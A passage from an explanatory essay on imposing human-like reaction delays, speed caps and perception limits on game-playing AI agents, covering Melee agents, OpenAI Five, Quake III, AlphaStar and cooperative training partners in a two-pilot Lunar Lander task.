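This input again gives the agent everything it needs from the past, as standard reinforcement learning assumes (the *Markov property*). But the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the delay. With |*S*| states, |*A*| actions and a delay of *d* steps, there are |*S*| × |*A*|ᵈ combinations. For the 2017 agent, which chose among 54 actions, a delay of one step multiplies the possibilities by 54, two steps by 2,916 and six steps by about 25 billion. A neural network can generalise, so it does not have to encounter every combination, but it must still learn how the queued actions combine.

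The queue contains only the agent's own actions. The opponent also acts during those *d* steps, and the agent cannot know how.

At 60 frames a second, each frame lasts 1,000/60 ≈ 16.7 milliseconds. The agents did not act on every frame, so a delay of *d* steps is longer than *d* frames. If an agent acts once every *f* frames, the queue delays its actions by *d* × *f* frames. An event also has to wait for the agent's next observation, which adds (*f* − 1)/2 frames on average:

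reaction time ≈ 16.7 × [*df* + (*f* − 1)/2] milliseconds

Firoiu and colleagues took 15 frames, or 250 milliseconds, as the reaction time of an average person, and 12 frames, or 200 milliseconds, as the shortest that is plausible for a human. The formula gives these values for their experiments:

| Experiment | Delay *d*, in steps | Frames per step *f* | Delay from the queue | With the average wait |
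|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Atari games | 0 to 5 | 4 | 0 to 333 ms | 25 to 358 ms |
| Melee, against the built-in opponent | 0 to 5 | 3 | 0 to 250 ms | 17 to 267 ms |
| Melee, agents with and without prediction | 4 | 3 | 200 ms | 217 ms |
| Melee, against a professional | 6 | 2 | 200 ms | 208 ms |
| Melee, against a professional | 7 | 2 | 233 ms | 242 ms |

The last two reaction times are close to the average of 231 milliseconds that Woods and colleagues measured for a single expected signal, so they are probably still faster than a human's during a match. The delay is also the same every time, unlike a human's.

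With ordinary training, a longer delay led to clearly lower scores in all the Atari games except *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the results were mixed. In Melee, agents with a longer delay learned more slowly and ended with lower rewards. Firoiu and colleagues believed that nobody had deliberately applied deep reinforcement learning to delayed actions before, but *Playing Smash Bros. with Neural Networks* lists a 2017 paper by Yash Sharma and Eli Friedman on this problem in Melee.

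### Predicting the present

People can return tennis serves despite their slow reactions, apparently by anticipating. In the flash-lag illusion, a moving object seems to be ahead of a stationary one that flashes beside it. One explanation is that we see the brain's prediction of the moving object's current position. Firoiu and colleagues gave their agent a similar ability to predict.

They trained a second network, *P*, to predict the next state from a state and an action. The agent starts from its latest observation and applies *P* once for each action in the queue:

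*s*ₜ,₀ = *s*ₜ

*s*ₜ,ᵢ₊₁ = *P*(*s*ₜ,ᵢ, *a*ₜ₋d₊ᵢ)

After *d* applications, it has an estimate of the state in which its new action will take effect. The policy network takes this estimate as input and can choose an action as if there were no delay.

In an invented example with a delay of three steps, a character stands at position 10, running moves it 2 units per step, and the queue contains "run right", "run right" and "jump". The first two predictions put the character at 12 and then 14, and the third puts it in the air, taking off from there. The policy should choose an action that is useful for a character in the air at 14, because an action chosen for a character on the ground at 10 would be wasted.

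Inside *P*, three smaller networks share the work:

*P*(*s*, *a*) = *F*(*s*, *a*) × [*s* + *D*(*s*, *a*)] + [1 − *F*(*s*, *a*)] × *N*(*s*, *a*)

*D* predicts a change to the old state, *N* predicts a new state from scratch, and *F* is a weight between 0 and 1 that can differ for each component of the state. Predicting the change makes sense for position, which usually changes a little at a time. A character's current move is one of more than three hundred and can switch completely from one step to the next. Another network with a memory gives all three information about earlier states.

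During training, the program compares each predicted state with the state the game actually reached. It also credits an action only with rewards from step *t* + *d* onwards, because the action cannot have caused earlier ones. This kind of reinforcement learning uses an additional network, the *critic*, to estimate future reward. The critic runs only during training, so the group could give it the true later state instead of a prediction.

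The model doesn't represent the opponent separately from the rest of the environment. It predicts a position as a single average with a fixed spread around it. If the opponent is equally likely to dodge left or right, the best single guess is the middle, where the opponent won't be. The *project nabla writeup* (2022) explains that human players handle this uncertainty with prepared strategies they call flowcharts, which cover several of the opponent's options at once.

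### The delayed agents' results

The group first trained three agents with a delay of four steps against Melee's built-in opponent. One predicted all four steps, one predicted two and one predicted none. The predicting agents did slightly worse. The built-in opponent is mostly predictable and easy to exploit, and running the predictive model slowed training. When the three agents trained against one another instead, the one that predicted all four steps won by a wide margin, so predicting half the delay was not enough.

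The group then played an agent against Professor Pro, the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world.

| Delay in steps | Steps predicted | Days of training | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Firoiu and colleagues say the predicting agents came close to even with him, which is a little generous for five wins and ten losses. These games are also weak evidence that prediction helps. If prediction made no difference and the five wins fell at random among the 21 games, the agent without prediction would still win none of its six games about 15 per cent of the time. The matches between the agents are better evidence.

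The results suggest that much of the 2017 agent's success came from its speed. That agent beat ten ranked professionals, including one ranked 16th, while the delayed agents lost to the player ranked 41st. The comparison is rough because the training method had also changed.

Firoiu and colleagues hoped that human limits would lead agents to more interesting and relatable strategies, but they reported only scores, so we do not know whether the delayed agents played more like people. The agents clearly acted more often than people do, however. An agent that acts on every second frame takes 1,800 actions a minute, while Firoiu and colleagues note that even top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400. A delay does not reduce this rate, which needs a separate cap.

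At the longest delay tested, nine steps or 300 milliseconds, the agent had to run its model nine times before each action to compensate for the delay. This computation made it too slow to keep up with the game, so it could not play against people.

### Later Melee agents

Later projects began with recordings of human play. Vlad Firoiu's successor to his 2017 agent, described by vladfi1 in *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, first learns to imitate recorded matches and then improves by playing against itself. According to the description, imitation makes it "play a lot more like a human" than the original, which used only reinforcement learning. The description does not give the agent's reaction time.

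*project nabla* (2022) also started from recordings, with nearly 100,000 files from tournament setups. Its agent had a delay of two frames (33 milliseconds), the same delay that had drawn criticism five years earlier. The developers left out human-like delay, although they report that many players consider an AI opponent fair only if its reaction time is comparable to a person's. An agent that learns human habits from recordings can still punish a mistake sooner than any person could notice it.

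### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each control a hero and try to destroy the other team's base. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 public games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five reacted.

The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the agent acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second. Its reaction time followed from two features of the program:

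1. The agent received frames in groups of four. A surprising event could fall on any frame of the group, so the agent had to wait for up to three more frames before it received the news.
2. The game did not stop while the network computed its response. It ran for another four frames, and only then could the action take effect.

The agent's reaction time therefore ranged from five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. OpenAI skipped frames partly to bring the agent closer to human reactions and partly to make the game run faster. It overlapped the game and the network only to save computing time. The agent trained under these conditions from the beginning. It could also time an action to a particular frame within a group of four, but it never learned to use this option.

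Berner and colleagues compare the agent's average reaction time with a human average of about 250 milliseconds, and add that people probably take longer in a real game of Dota. The difference may be large. If people need 559 milliseconds to shoot at a newly visible opponent in Quake III, they are probably no faster in Dota, where they must first decide which of several spells to cast. The agent also reacted as fast in a confused fight among ten heroes as in a duel, because its delay did not depend on the situation.

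OpenAI Five had other advantages besides reaction time. At every step, it received all the information available to its team as numbers, while a person has to move the view around the map and click on heroes to learn the same things. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. Human teammates have to tell each other what they have noticed and what they intend, but the copies received nearly identical observations and used the same rule to act on them. Training strengthened this coordination through a setting called *team spirit*, which determined how much of each hero's reward the whole team shared. OpenAI ultimately wanted full sharing, under which no hero gains anything at the team's expense.

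OpenAI did not think that observing the game differently gave the agent a significant advantage over people. This is plausible for long-term strategy but less so for fights, where a player who can read ten exact health values at once has less to guess.

As Berner and colleagues summarise the players' comments, the agent played much as people do in many broad respects, but it moved heroes around the map more often and used its slow-to-recharge abilities sooner. It also seemed to judge very precisely when it was still worth attacking with a hero low on health, whereas people tend to retreat. That habit may depend on the agent's precision. Most people would be taking a poor risk with an attack that succeeds only if they judge the damage exactly and react at once, but the same attack is a good risk for OpenAI Five.

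### Limits after training and limits during it

In the invented shooter, the agent does better when a limit applies from the start of training than when it is added afterwards. The agent that trained with almost perfect aim learned to run at full speed. If the designer then adds the aiming error that grows with speed, the agent still runs at full speed because its policy has not changed. Its hit rate drops to 38 per cent and its payoff to 0.18. The agent that trained with the same error from the start slows down and gets a payoff of 0.29.

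A test on the finished agent would therefore underestimate what an agent with human aim can achieve, as the Quake III researchers warned about their own results. It would also give a misleading picture of the behaviour, because the impaired agent sprints about and misses most of its shots, which neither a perfect marksman nor a sensible person would do. Impairing a trained agent is an easy way to find out how much it relies on one ability, but a designer who wants an agent to play like a person needs to impose the limit before or during training, so that the agent can adapt its strategy.

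DeepMind later did this in Quake III as well, and *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports on agents trained with their observations delayed by 267 milliseconds. Added to the original agents' reaction time of 258 milliseconds, this delay would give about 525, close to the human 559, unless the new agents learned to anticipate and shoot earlier. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but captured, picked up and recovered more flags. Strong human players won 21 per cent of their games against them, intermediate players 12 per cent, and the testers whose task was to find weaknesses 30 per cent.

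This is better evidence than the impairment test that the agents' success did not depend on fast reactions, because the agents had adapted to a real delay and were playing against people. It also shows that a human-like delay does not reduce an agent to human strength.

An agent can compensate for a limit more than its designer intends, which is why Klar and colleagues kept their simulated mouse user uncertain about its own mouse. People also compensate by predicting, so prediction alone doesn't make an agent unlike a human. But a limit on reaction time doesn't restrict how well an agent predicts, and the agent may predict far better than people can.

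The Quake III researchers also compared the style of agents and people. They had a program sort two-second stretches of play into 32 types, such as defending the base or following a teammate, and counted how often each occurred. The original agents, which had no added delay, overtook strong human players after about 180,000 training games and, by this measure, resembled people most at about 200,000. As training continued to 450,000 games, the agents became stronger but less like people.

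## AlphaStar and the limits on speed and view in StarCraft II

The delayed Melee agents could still act 1,800 times a minute, because a reaction delay does not limit how often an agent acts. Such speed helps especially in *StarCraft II*, a strategy game in which both players act at the same time and each may control hundreds of units. Players send workers to gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. They call managing the economy *macro* and controlling individual units in battle *micro*. A player with the smaller army can often win through better micro.

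Players measure speed in actions per minute, or APM. Professionals make more than 300, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. The count includes commands that achieve nothing, such as repeating an order to send a unit to the same spot. *Effective APM* leaves these out.

DeepMind's agent AlphaStar played people under two sets of limits. In the matches DeepMind released in January 2019, its average speed looked human, but many viewers thought it had won through superhuman control. DeepMind then tightened the cap on its actions, made it view the map through a camera, and entered it anonymously on the game's public servers.

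### The first matches

AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved by playing against other versions of itself. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), by five games to none each. TLO played Protoss, one of the game's three races, though he doesn't play it professionally. MaNa specialises in Protoss and ranked higher than TLO.

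Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, explains that the game gave the agent a list of units and buildings, with their positions, damage and available actions, instead of a screen image. The agent replied with commands that named units and coordinates directly. The list covered the whole map except for areas hidden by the "fog of war", which none of the agent's own units could see. A person sees one screenful of the map in detail, plus a small overview map in the corner, and has to move the camera to see the rest.

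Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, said afterwards that the team had relaxed the limit on the view mostly to save computation. A game without camera movements took the agent about 1,000 moves, and camera movements could make it two or three times as long. The wider view also helped the agent play, because it spent no actions on looking around and could direct units on several sides of the map at once, which Korzekwa says it did very effectively against MaNa.

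### Fifty actions in one second

DeepMind did cap the agent's speed in these matches. Vinyals said that the team took the values from human statistics, and that the program ignored any action over the limit:

| Period | Highest average APM allowed | Actions allowed in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

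A limit of 600 APM over five seconds allows 600 × 5/60 = 50 actions, but the rule doesn't require them to be spread evenly. A person who clicks ten times a second for five seconds averages 600 APM, and so does an agent that takes 50 actions in the first second, at a rate of 3,000 APM, and then waits for four seconds.

The limits over longer periods do not prevent such bursts. An agent could take 50 actions in one second, wait nine seconds and repeat this for the entire match without breaking any of the four limits. Its average would be 300 APM, which is ordinary for a professional.

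The game's clock probably slowed the real agent somewhat. It advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, or roughly 22 a second. If the agent issued at most one action per step, using up its 50 actions took a little over two seconds, a rate of about 1,300 APM. Viewers reported that the on-screen counter rose above 1,000 during battles, which would be consistent with this. Vinyals said instead that the counter counts some actions more than once. Both explanations could be true, and either way the published cap did not rule out a burst at that speed.

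### What the players did at their fastest

Korzekwa compared the commands themselves. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar appeared slower. It averaged 180 APM to MaNa's 270, and its fastest five seconds reached 495 APM to his 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when he was rapidly switching his selection between his workers and his main building without giving new orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the match, while it was moving units into position, concentrating fire on the weakest enemies and using special abilities to lift others off the ground.

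To see how fast people are in battle, Korzekwa examined about ten bursts of activity from each of 15 games between professionals, and did the same for AlphaStar's five games against MaNa.

| Average over five seconds | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals, frequent peaks outside battle | 550 to 600 |
| Professionals, usual peaks in battle | 200 to 350 |
| Lowest battle peak of a professional who won | 215 |
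| AlphaStar, lowest battle peak in a win against MaNa | just under 500 |

Korzekwa could not say with confidence that any professional had exceeded 400 to 450 actions per minute (APM) in battle, after excluding redundant clicks and orders to the economy. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds in 14 battles and more than 500 in six, without any misplaced clicks. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar's speed probably affected the matches substantially, although he finds the question harder to answer than many of DeepMind's critics assumed.

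His sample is small and he chose the bursts by hand, but they still show a flaw in how the cap was set. People reach 600 APM mainly when speed is easy, for example when they hold down a key to repeat an order. In one ten-second burst by the champion Serral, about a third of the 100 actions came from holding down keys. If a designer bases an agent's cap on such peaks, the agent, which has no need for idle clicks, can use that speed in fights, where people can't reach it.

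### The rematch with a camera

On 24 January 2019, during the broadcast that revealed the earlier results, MaNa played a new version of AlphaStar live. This version saw about one screenful of the map in detail and had to use actions to move its view. MaNa won. He repeatedly sent an airborne attack into the agent's base, and each time AlphaStar turned its whole army around to chase the attackers, arrived too late and marched out again.

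The camera may have taken away the agent's advantage, but the new version had also trained for only half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Korzekwa considers a third explanation, that the agents had always had such flaws and MaNa needed a few games to find one. One game is not enough to determine the cause, but he puts more weight on the camera and the shorter training, partly because the new version seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map.

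DeepMind later tested the camera more directly in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), which compared two agents that had only learned to imitate people. Against one of the game's stronger built-in bots, the agent with a camera won 87 per cent of its games and the agent without one won 96 per cent. The camera is therefore a moderate handicap, at least for an agent that has not yet trained to win.

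### The version in *Nature*

In October 2019, Vinyals and colleagues described in *Nature* a new version of AlphaStar that could play all three races. They wrote that there is no agreed definition of fairness in real-time matches between humans and computers. They settled the playing conditions with professional players and employees of Blizzard, the game's publisher.

The agent still received a list of units, but much of the detail now depended on where it pointed its camera. For an enemy unit outside the camera view, it received the unit's owner, position and display status (for example, a remembered snapshot of a building now under the fog of war), but not its type. It could also place buildings only within the view. Moving the camera was itself an action, so the agent had to choose which part of the map to look at, much as a person does.

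The agent kept some advantages over human players. It could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, whereas a person has to drag a box around them or assign them to a numbered group beforehand. It could target places outside the camera view more precisely than a person can, though it was less precise within the view. It also received information that people must remember or infer, such as how soon an enemy's weapon could fire again and which units were hidden behind others.

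The new cap allowed at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, an average of 264 a minute. That is less than half the 50 actions allowed by the earlier cap, though the two rules count actions slightly differently. The new average is also within the range of 200 to 350 APM that Korzekwa found for professionals in battle. But because the cap still applies over five seconds, an agent that acts at every 45-millisecond step of the game's clock can use all 22 actions in 990 milliseconds. A burst of 1,300 APM is therefore still possible, but for one second instead of two.

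AlphaStar also took about 110 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action. It chose in advance when it would next observe the game, on average 370 milliseconds later, and could not react to events in between until that next observation.

### Comparing its speed with people's

Vinyals and colleagues recorded speeds in games on Battle.net, StarCraft II's online service. The "one in a thousand" column gives the speed a player exceeded only 0.1 per cent of the time.

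| Race and player | Average APM | Average effective APM | Effective APM, one in a thousand | Highest effective APM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, AlphaStar | 200 | 183 | 487 | 571 |
| Terran, people | 260 | 174 | 671 | 873 |
| Protoss, AlphaStar | 205 | 187 | 503 | 587 |
| Protoss, people | 234 | 165 | 739 | 1,814 |
| Zerg, AlphaStar | 259 | 211 | 655 | 823 |
| Zerg, people | 317 | 205 | 1,259 | 4,166 |

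AlphaStar took fewer actions than people overall, but slightly more that were effective. As Terran, 92 per cent of its actions were effective, compared with 67 per cent of people's. A cap on all actions would not have accounted for this difference. At the human Terran average of 260 APM, with the same share of its actions effective, AlphaStar would have made about 238 effective actions a minute, compared with 174 for people.

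The agent's peaks were substantially lower than people's, as the paper emphasises, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The human maximum of 4,166 a minute most likely comes from a held key, since nobody presses a key 69 times a second. Zerg players often order many new units at once, and each order may count as effective because it produces a unit. The averages and peaks in the table also combine battles with quiet periods, so they cannot show whether AlphaStar fought faster than people. That would take a comparison that, like Korzekwa's, counts the commands given in battle separately.

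AlphaStar's peak action rates are well above the average of 264 actions a minute that its cap allows. According to the paper, the cap and the game's counter measure different things, and converting between them is not simple. Short bursts within the cap's five-second window may also explain some of the difference.

### How much the cap affected its strength

Vinyals and colleagues trained more agents under looser and tighter caps. To save time, they used one map, only Protoss players and less training. The ratings below work like those in chess and come from games against other agents. The built-in bot mentioned above is rated 603.

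| Cap compared with AlphaStar's | Non-duplicate actions per 5 seconds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 |

Halving the cap made almost no difference to performance. An agent limited to about 66 actions a minute, a quarter of AlphaStar's allowance, was even rated higher than one with no limit. Vinyals and colleagues had not expected a looser cap to weaken an agent. They suggest that a fast agent spends its training perfecting unit control instead of learning a variety of strategies.

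If they are right, the cap affected the agent's style as well as its speed. Limiting an agent's actions in StarCraft seems to encourage it to win by strategy, much as an aiming error that grew with speed made the agent in the invented shooter slow down to shoot.

Despite these results, speed may still have mattered against people. The agents in the experiment played other programs and had less time to train, and the fast agents might have caught up with more training. AlphaStar won all ten games against professionals in December 2018, when it had a much looser cap and a view of the whole map.

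### The influence of human data

DeepMind also used training data to keep AlphaStar close to human play. It first trained the agent to predict people's actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, and used the result as a human reference policy. While the agent then trained to win, it received a penalty whenever its action probabilities departed from those of the reference policy. In some training games it also earned a reward for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a recorded player.

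The human data was meant to help the agent find good strategies. A player who wants to use an invisible aircraft, for example, needs several buildings and a research project first, and an agent that experiments at random will almost never complete such a sequence. In the simplified experiments, an agent trained without any human data had a rating of 149. Starting from the imitating policy raised the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty for departing from that policy raised it to 1,400, and adding the rewards for following recorded strategies raised it to 1,540.

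The human data may also have made up for limits missing from the interface. According to Vinyals and colleagues, AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its ability to select any units anywhere or to target distant places precisely, because it had learned from people who could not do these things. This is plausible, but they support it only with the judgement of TLO, who advised the team and is a co-author of the paper. Counting how often the agent selected units in ways impossible with a mouse would have been a better test.

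### Playing anonymously on Battle.net

AlphaStar played anonymously on the European server against people who had opted in to possibly facing it. The final version won 61 of its 90 games: 25 of 30 as Protoss and 18 of 30 each as Terran and Zerg. With all three races, its ratings put it in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 active players. The policy trained only to imitate human players ranked above 84 per cent.

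TLO thought that the agent no longer felt superhuman, and certainly did nothing that a human could not in theory do. He wrote that its control was excellent, but that it did not always notice everything when he attacked in several places at once. He had helped to set the limits, so he was hardly an independent judge. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's announcement of the results, also quotes two other professionals. MaNa enjoyed the games under the new limits and could still spot weaknesses. Diego Schwimer, who plays as Kelazhur, said AlphaStar had the speed of the best professionals but called its play "unimaginably unusual".

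Kelazhur's comment illustrates how an agent can be within human limits without being statistically human-like. DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed and view, and human data kept it near human strategies during training, but it developed a style that a professional did not recognise.

Some players did not even accept that AlphaStar stayed within human limits. An intermediate version, trained for 27 days, played on three accounts. Scientific American reports that players noticed after 50 games that these accounts had all played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In the replays, they saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person. DeepMind responded by changing accounts regularly.

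The players' discovery is not a clean test of whether AlphaStar could pass as human, because the matching numbers of games had already aroused suspicion, and people who suspect a bot will look for proof. The report also does not describe the actions. The agent may have given an order to a scattered group of units that a person could not have selected so quickly. If so, it used one of the abilities that the paper suggests it left unused.

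### Should the limits match a person exactly?

The case for matching human limits as fully as possible is that an agent that wins by exceeding them has solved a different and perhaps easier game. StarCraft's designers balanced its units for human players, and a unit that is fair when a player can steer only a few at a time may be unbeatable when a program steers fifty separately. Earlier StarCraft bots took tens of thousands of actions a minute, and Vinyals and colleagues say that such abilities make some strategies useless.

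David Choi worked on AlphaStar's interface and later wrote a thesis about such designs. In *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020) argues that any departure from the way people interact with a game distorts the game itself. Chess with unlimited time, he says, becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, while chess with a microsecond per move becomes a contest in writing efficient code, with little room for planning. The pieces still move the same way in both cases, but the problem is no longer the one that made chess interesting to researchers.

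Choi sees fairness mainly as a way to ensure that research addresses the right problem. He also wants an interface to capture the game's complexity and suit neural networks, and these aims can conflict with human likeness. The first AlphaStar had no camera because camera movements made games longer and training more expensive.

However, exact matching has no obvious end point. A reader commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that if DeepMind found a fair limit on APM, critics could object that the agent clicks with perfect precision. If the agent then had to move a virtual mouse, they could object that human eyes cannot take in the whole screen at once. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) argue more generally in *Leveling the Playing Field* that programs differ from people in so many ways that no game offers a completely fair comparison. They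 add that a program that matched humans in every relevant way would have to be human, or very nearly so, in body, mind and social life.

I think this rules out demanding perfect equality, but a designer can still be asked to remove the differences that most affect a particular game. The camera view and the limit on non-duplicate actions removed two large ones. The comparison was still not fair in every respect, but these changes made AlphaStar's wins better evidence that it could play the same game people play.

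### Limits below human level

A simpler approach is to set each limit clearly below what people can do, so that nobody has to decide exactly how fast a professional is. If an agent acts more slowly than its opponents and still wins, its speed cannot explain the result. Korzekwa notes that some observers will be impressed only by a win at less than human APM. He suggests that a limit near the lowest speed at which professionals win would be reasonable. In his sample, that speed was 215 APM in battle, or about 18 actions in five seconds.

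AlphaStar's cap of 22 actions per five seconds is slightly higher, but experiments with different caps suggest that DeepMind could have set it lower. With a cap of 11, or 132 actions a minute, the agent's rating fell by only four points. A match against professionals under that cap would have settled much of the argument about speed.

But a low cap on actions does not make up for an unlimited ability elsewhere. An agent that may act only twice a second can still make every click perfect and time its actions by reading exact numbers. The designer would again have to list every such ability and set a limit below human level for each.

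This approach is a good way to test whether an agent can win by strategy, but an upper limit on speed is not enough for a game developer who wants a believable opponent. People expect a strong player to make 300 actions a minute, so an agent restricted to 66 would look strange to them. To be believable, the agent should also speed up and slow down as a person does, and some of its actions should probably be wasted.

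### Speed of calculation

Others consider mechanical limits irrelevant because a computer's main advantage is fast calculation. Suppose a soldier's weapon needs one second to reload. A player can keep the soldier safer by stepping back after each shot and returning just as the weapon is ready. This takes at most two orders a second, which many people could manage for one soldier. But AlphaStar received the remaining reload time as a number, so it could time each order exactly, while a person has to estimate it. With 20 soldiers, it could also compute which one was in most danger and use its next action on that soldier. A cap on actions doesn't remove this ability, and may make it more valuable because each action matters more.

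According to Canaan and colleagues, the AI researcher Mike Cook observed that OpenAI's Dota 2 agents interrupted spells and combined powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for humans, even though their reaction time was in theory comparable to people's. Each reaction was plausible on its own, but people cannot make such complicated decisions so quickly and reliably.

Canaan and colleagues also report that a writer named Huang argued AlphaStar's control of many units at once was a merit, because DeepMind meant its research to help with complex real-world problems and an agent working on one should use whatever advantages it has. Nobody would want a program that manages a power grid to react as slowly as its human predecessor. This argument seems right for agents whose purpose is to solve problems, and it explains why the dispute was so hard to settle. DeepMind was using StarCraft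 both to develop general methods and to compare a machine with people, and superhuman control is welcome when developing methods but undermines the comparison.

The argument about calculation shows that limits on speed and view are not enough to make agents human-like, but it does not show that the limits are pointless. The commenter who thought the debate misguided also thought that AlphaStar gave a good preview of what a fair fight would eventually look like. If the capped agents did learn more varied strategies than the uncapped ones, mechanical limits can change the kind of intelligence that training produces, even if they do not reduce it.

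### Agents that use the screen, keyboard and mouse

Critics of OpenAI Five had already proposed that game-playing agents should learn directly from the picture on the screen, and some recent agents do. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and controlling a virtual keyboard and mouse. A designer using such an interface no longer has to decide which facts an agent may read from the game's memory or how it should move the camera.

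In StarCraft, this would remove several of AlphaStar's remaining advantages at once. The agent would have to select units with a box or a numbered group. It could see an enemy's reload time only if the game displayed it, and it could not see a unit hidden behind another. These restrictions would follow from the devices, so nobody would need to think of each one.

But unless the designer limits how a virtual mouse moves, the program can send the cursor across the screen in a single frame and stop exactly on the target. The mouse user whom Klar and colleagues studied needed about 0.95 seconds to cross 850 pixels to a small target. At that pace, 22 such clicks would take 21 seconds, while AlphaStar's cap would allow them within one second. Professional players are faster than that user, and much of StarCraft needs only the keyboard, but no person can click on 22 distant targets in a second.

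This problem arose in practice with the Quake III agents, which also played from images of the screen but shot sooner and more accurately than people did.

An agent that uses a screen, keyboard and mouse may still act at a human pace because a large neural network can be slow to compute each action, or because a policy that has learned mostly from recordings tends to copy their timing. Neither limit is dependable, since faster hardware removes the first and training to win can override the second. To keep the agent within human limits, a designer would still have to cap how often it presses keys, delay its responses and make its cursor slower or less accurate when the target is small or far away. Tournament organisers have a similar rule for people. Canaan and colleagues mention players whom organisers disqualified for using mice programmed to carry out a series of actions at one click, even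 though the players had an ordinary screen and an ordinary-looking mouse.

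## Training partners with human delays and perception

DeepMind limited AlphaStar to make its games against people fair. Human limits serve a different purpose when an agent is meant to be a person's teammate. A cooperative agent usually learns alongside other programs, and if those programs react within a frame or two, it will come to rely on teammates reacting that quickly.

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen. Agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves, but much worse when paired with a model of a human player. Agents that learn together can settle on private conventions that a new partner doesn't know.

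Training an agent with a model of human play helps, but building the model requires recordings of people playing. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, avoided this requirement with a method called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). They trained several agents by self-play, kept copies from earlier stages of training as weaker partners, and trained a final agent to work well with all of them. The final agent scored higher with people than an agent trained with a human model, and people strongly preferred it.

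In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) aim for *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a partner one has never met. A half-trained network is clumsy for different reasons than a person is, so they train partners fully but give them slow reactions and imprecise perception.

### A lander with two pilots

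The task is a two-player version of *Lunar Lander*, a game in which a small craft must land between two flags. The agent in training (the *teaming agent*) switches the main engine on or off, and the simulated person fires the left thruster, the right thruster or neither. Neither can override the other or land the craft alone.

Both receive the same reward. It rises as the craft approaches the pad, slows down and becomes more upright, and falls with every frame of thrust. A crash subtracts 100 points and a landing adds 100. A landing outside the landing zone also incurs a penalty, which grows from 25 points just outside the zone to 100 at the edge of the screen.

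Simmons and colleagues considered making some partners risk-seeking and others cautious, but decided that this would build in the designer's own idea of how people differ. Instead, their partners pursue the ordinary objective as well as their limits allow. This idea has a long history in the study of computer users. Card and Newell (1981), in *Are We Ready for a Cognitive Engineering?*, stated as a principle that people act rationally towards their goals, within the limits of their knowledge and processing ability.

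### Delays that vary

The game runs at 50 frames a second, so a frame lasts 20 milliseconds. Four limits apply to a partner's timing:

| Limit | Frames | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Processing delay, before the partner sees a change | 4.0 to 5.5 | 80 to 110 |
| Mechanical delay, before its action takes effect | 3.0 to 4.0 | 60 to 80 |
| Refractory period, before it can begin another action | 6.0 to 7.5 | 120 to 150 |
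| Shortest possible press | 4 | 80 |

The ranges in the first three rows are for averages. The program draws new delays at the start of each game and whenever the partner commits to a new input. It does not draw new delays when the partner releases a control, on the assumption that stopping takes less thought than starting.

The delayed Melee agents had the same delay every time. Here the program draws each delay from an *exponentially modified Gaussian*, or ex-Gaussian, distribution. It adds a number from a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* to a number from an exponential distribution with mean *τ*. The exponential number is never negative, usually small and occasionally large, so it produces a long tail of slow responses.

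Human reaction times usually have such a tail. *On the efficacy of procedures to normalize Ex-Gaussian distributions* describes a two-stage explanation. A person first accumulates enough evidence to decide, and the time this takes is roughly exponentially distributed. The person then chooses and makes the movement, and the duration of this stage is roughly normally distributed because many small influences affect it. Simmons and colleagues also cite lapses of attention. The long tail is sometimes on the fast side instead, as it was for 11,291 of the 21,406 participants in a data set analysed in *Variable rather than extreme slow reaction times distinguish brain states*.

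*Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions* gives the mean of an ex-Gaussian as *μ* + *τ* and its variance as *σ*² + *τ*². For a partner in the middle of the range, the processing delay has *μ* = 4.75, *σ* = 0.6 and *τ* = 1.5 frames, so its mean is 6.25 frames. The mechanical delay has *μ* = 3.5 and *σ* = *τ* = 0.5 frames, so its mean is 4 frames. The total delay averages 10.25 frames, or 205 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 35 milliseconds. This spread is close to the 40 milliseconds by which a typical person varied in Woods and colleagues' laboratory test.

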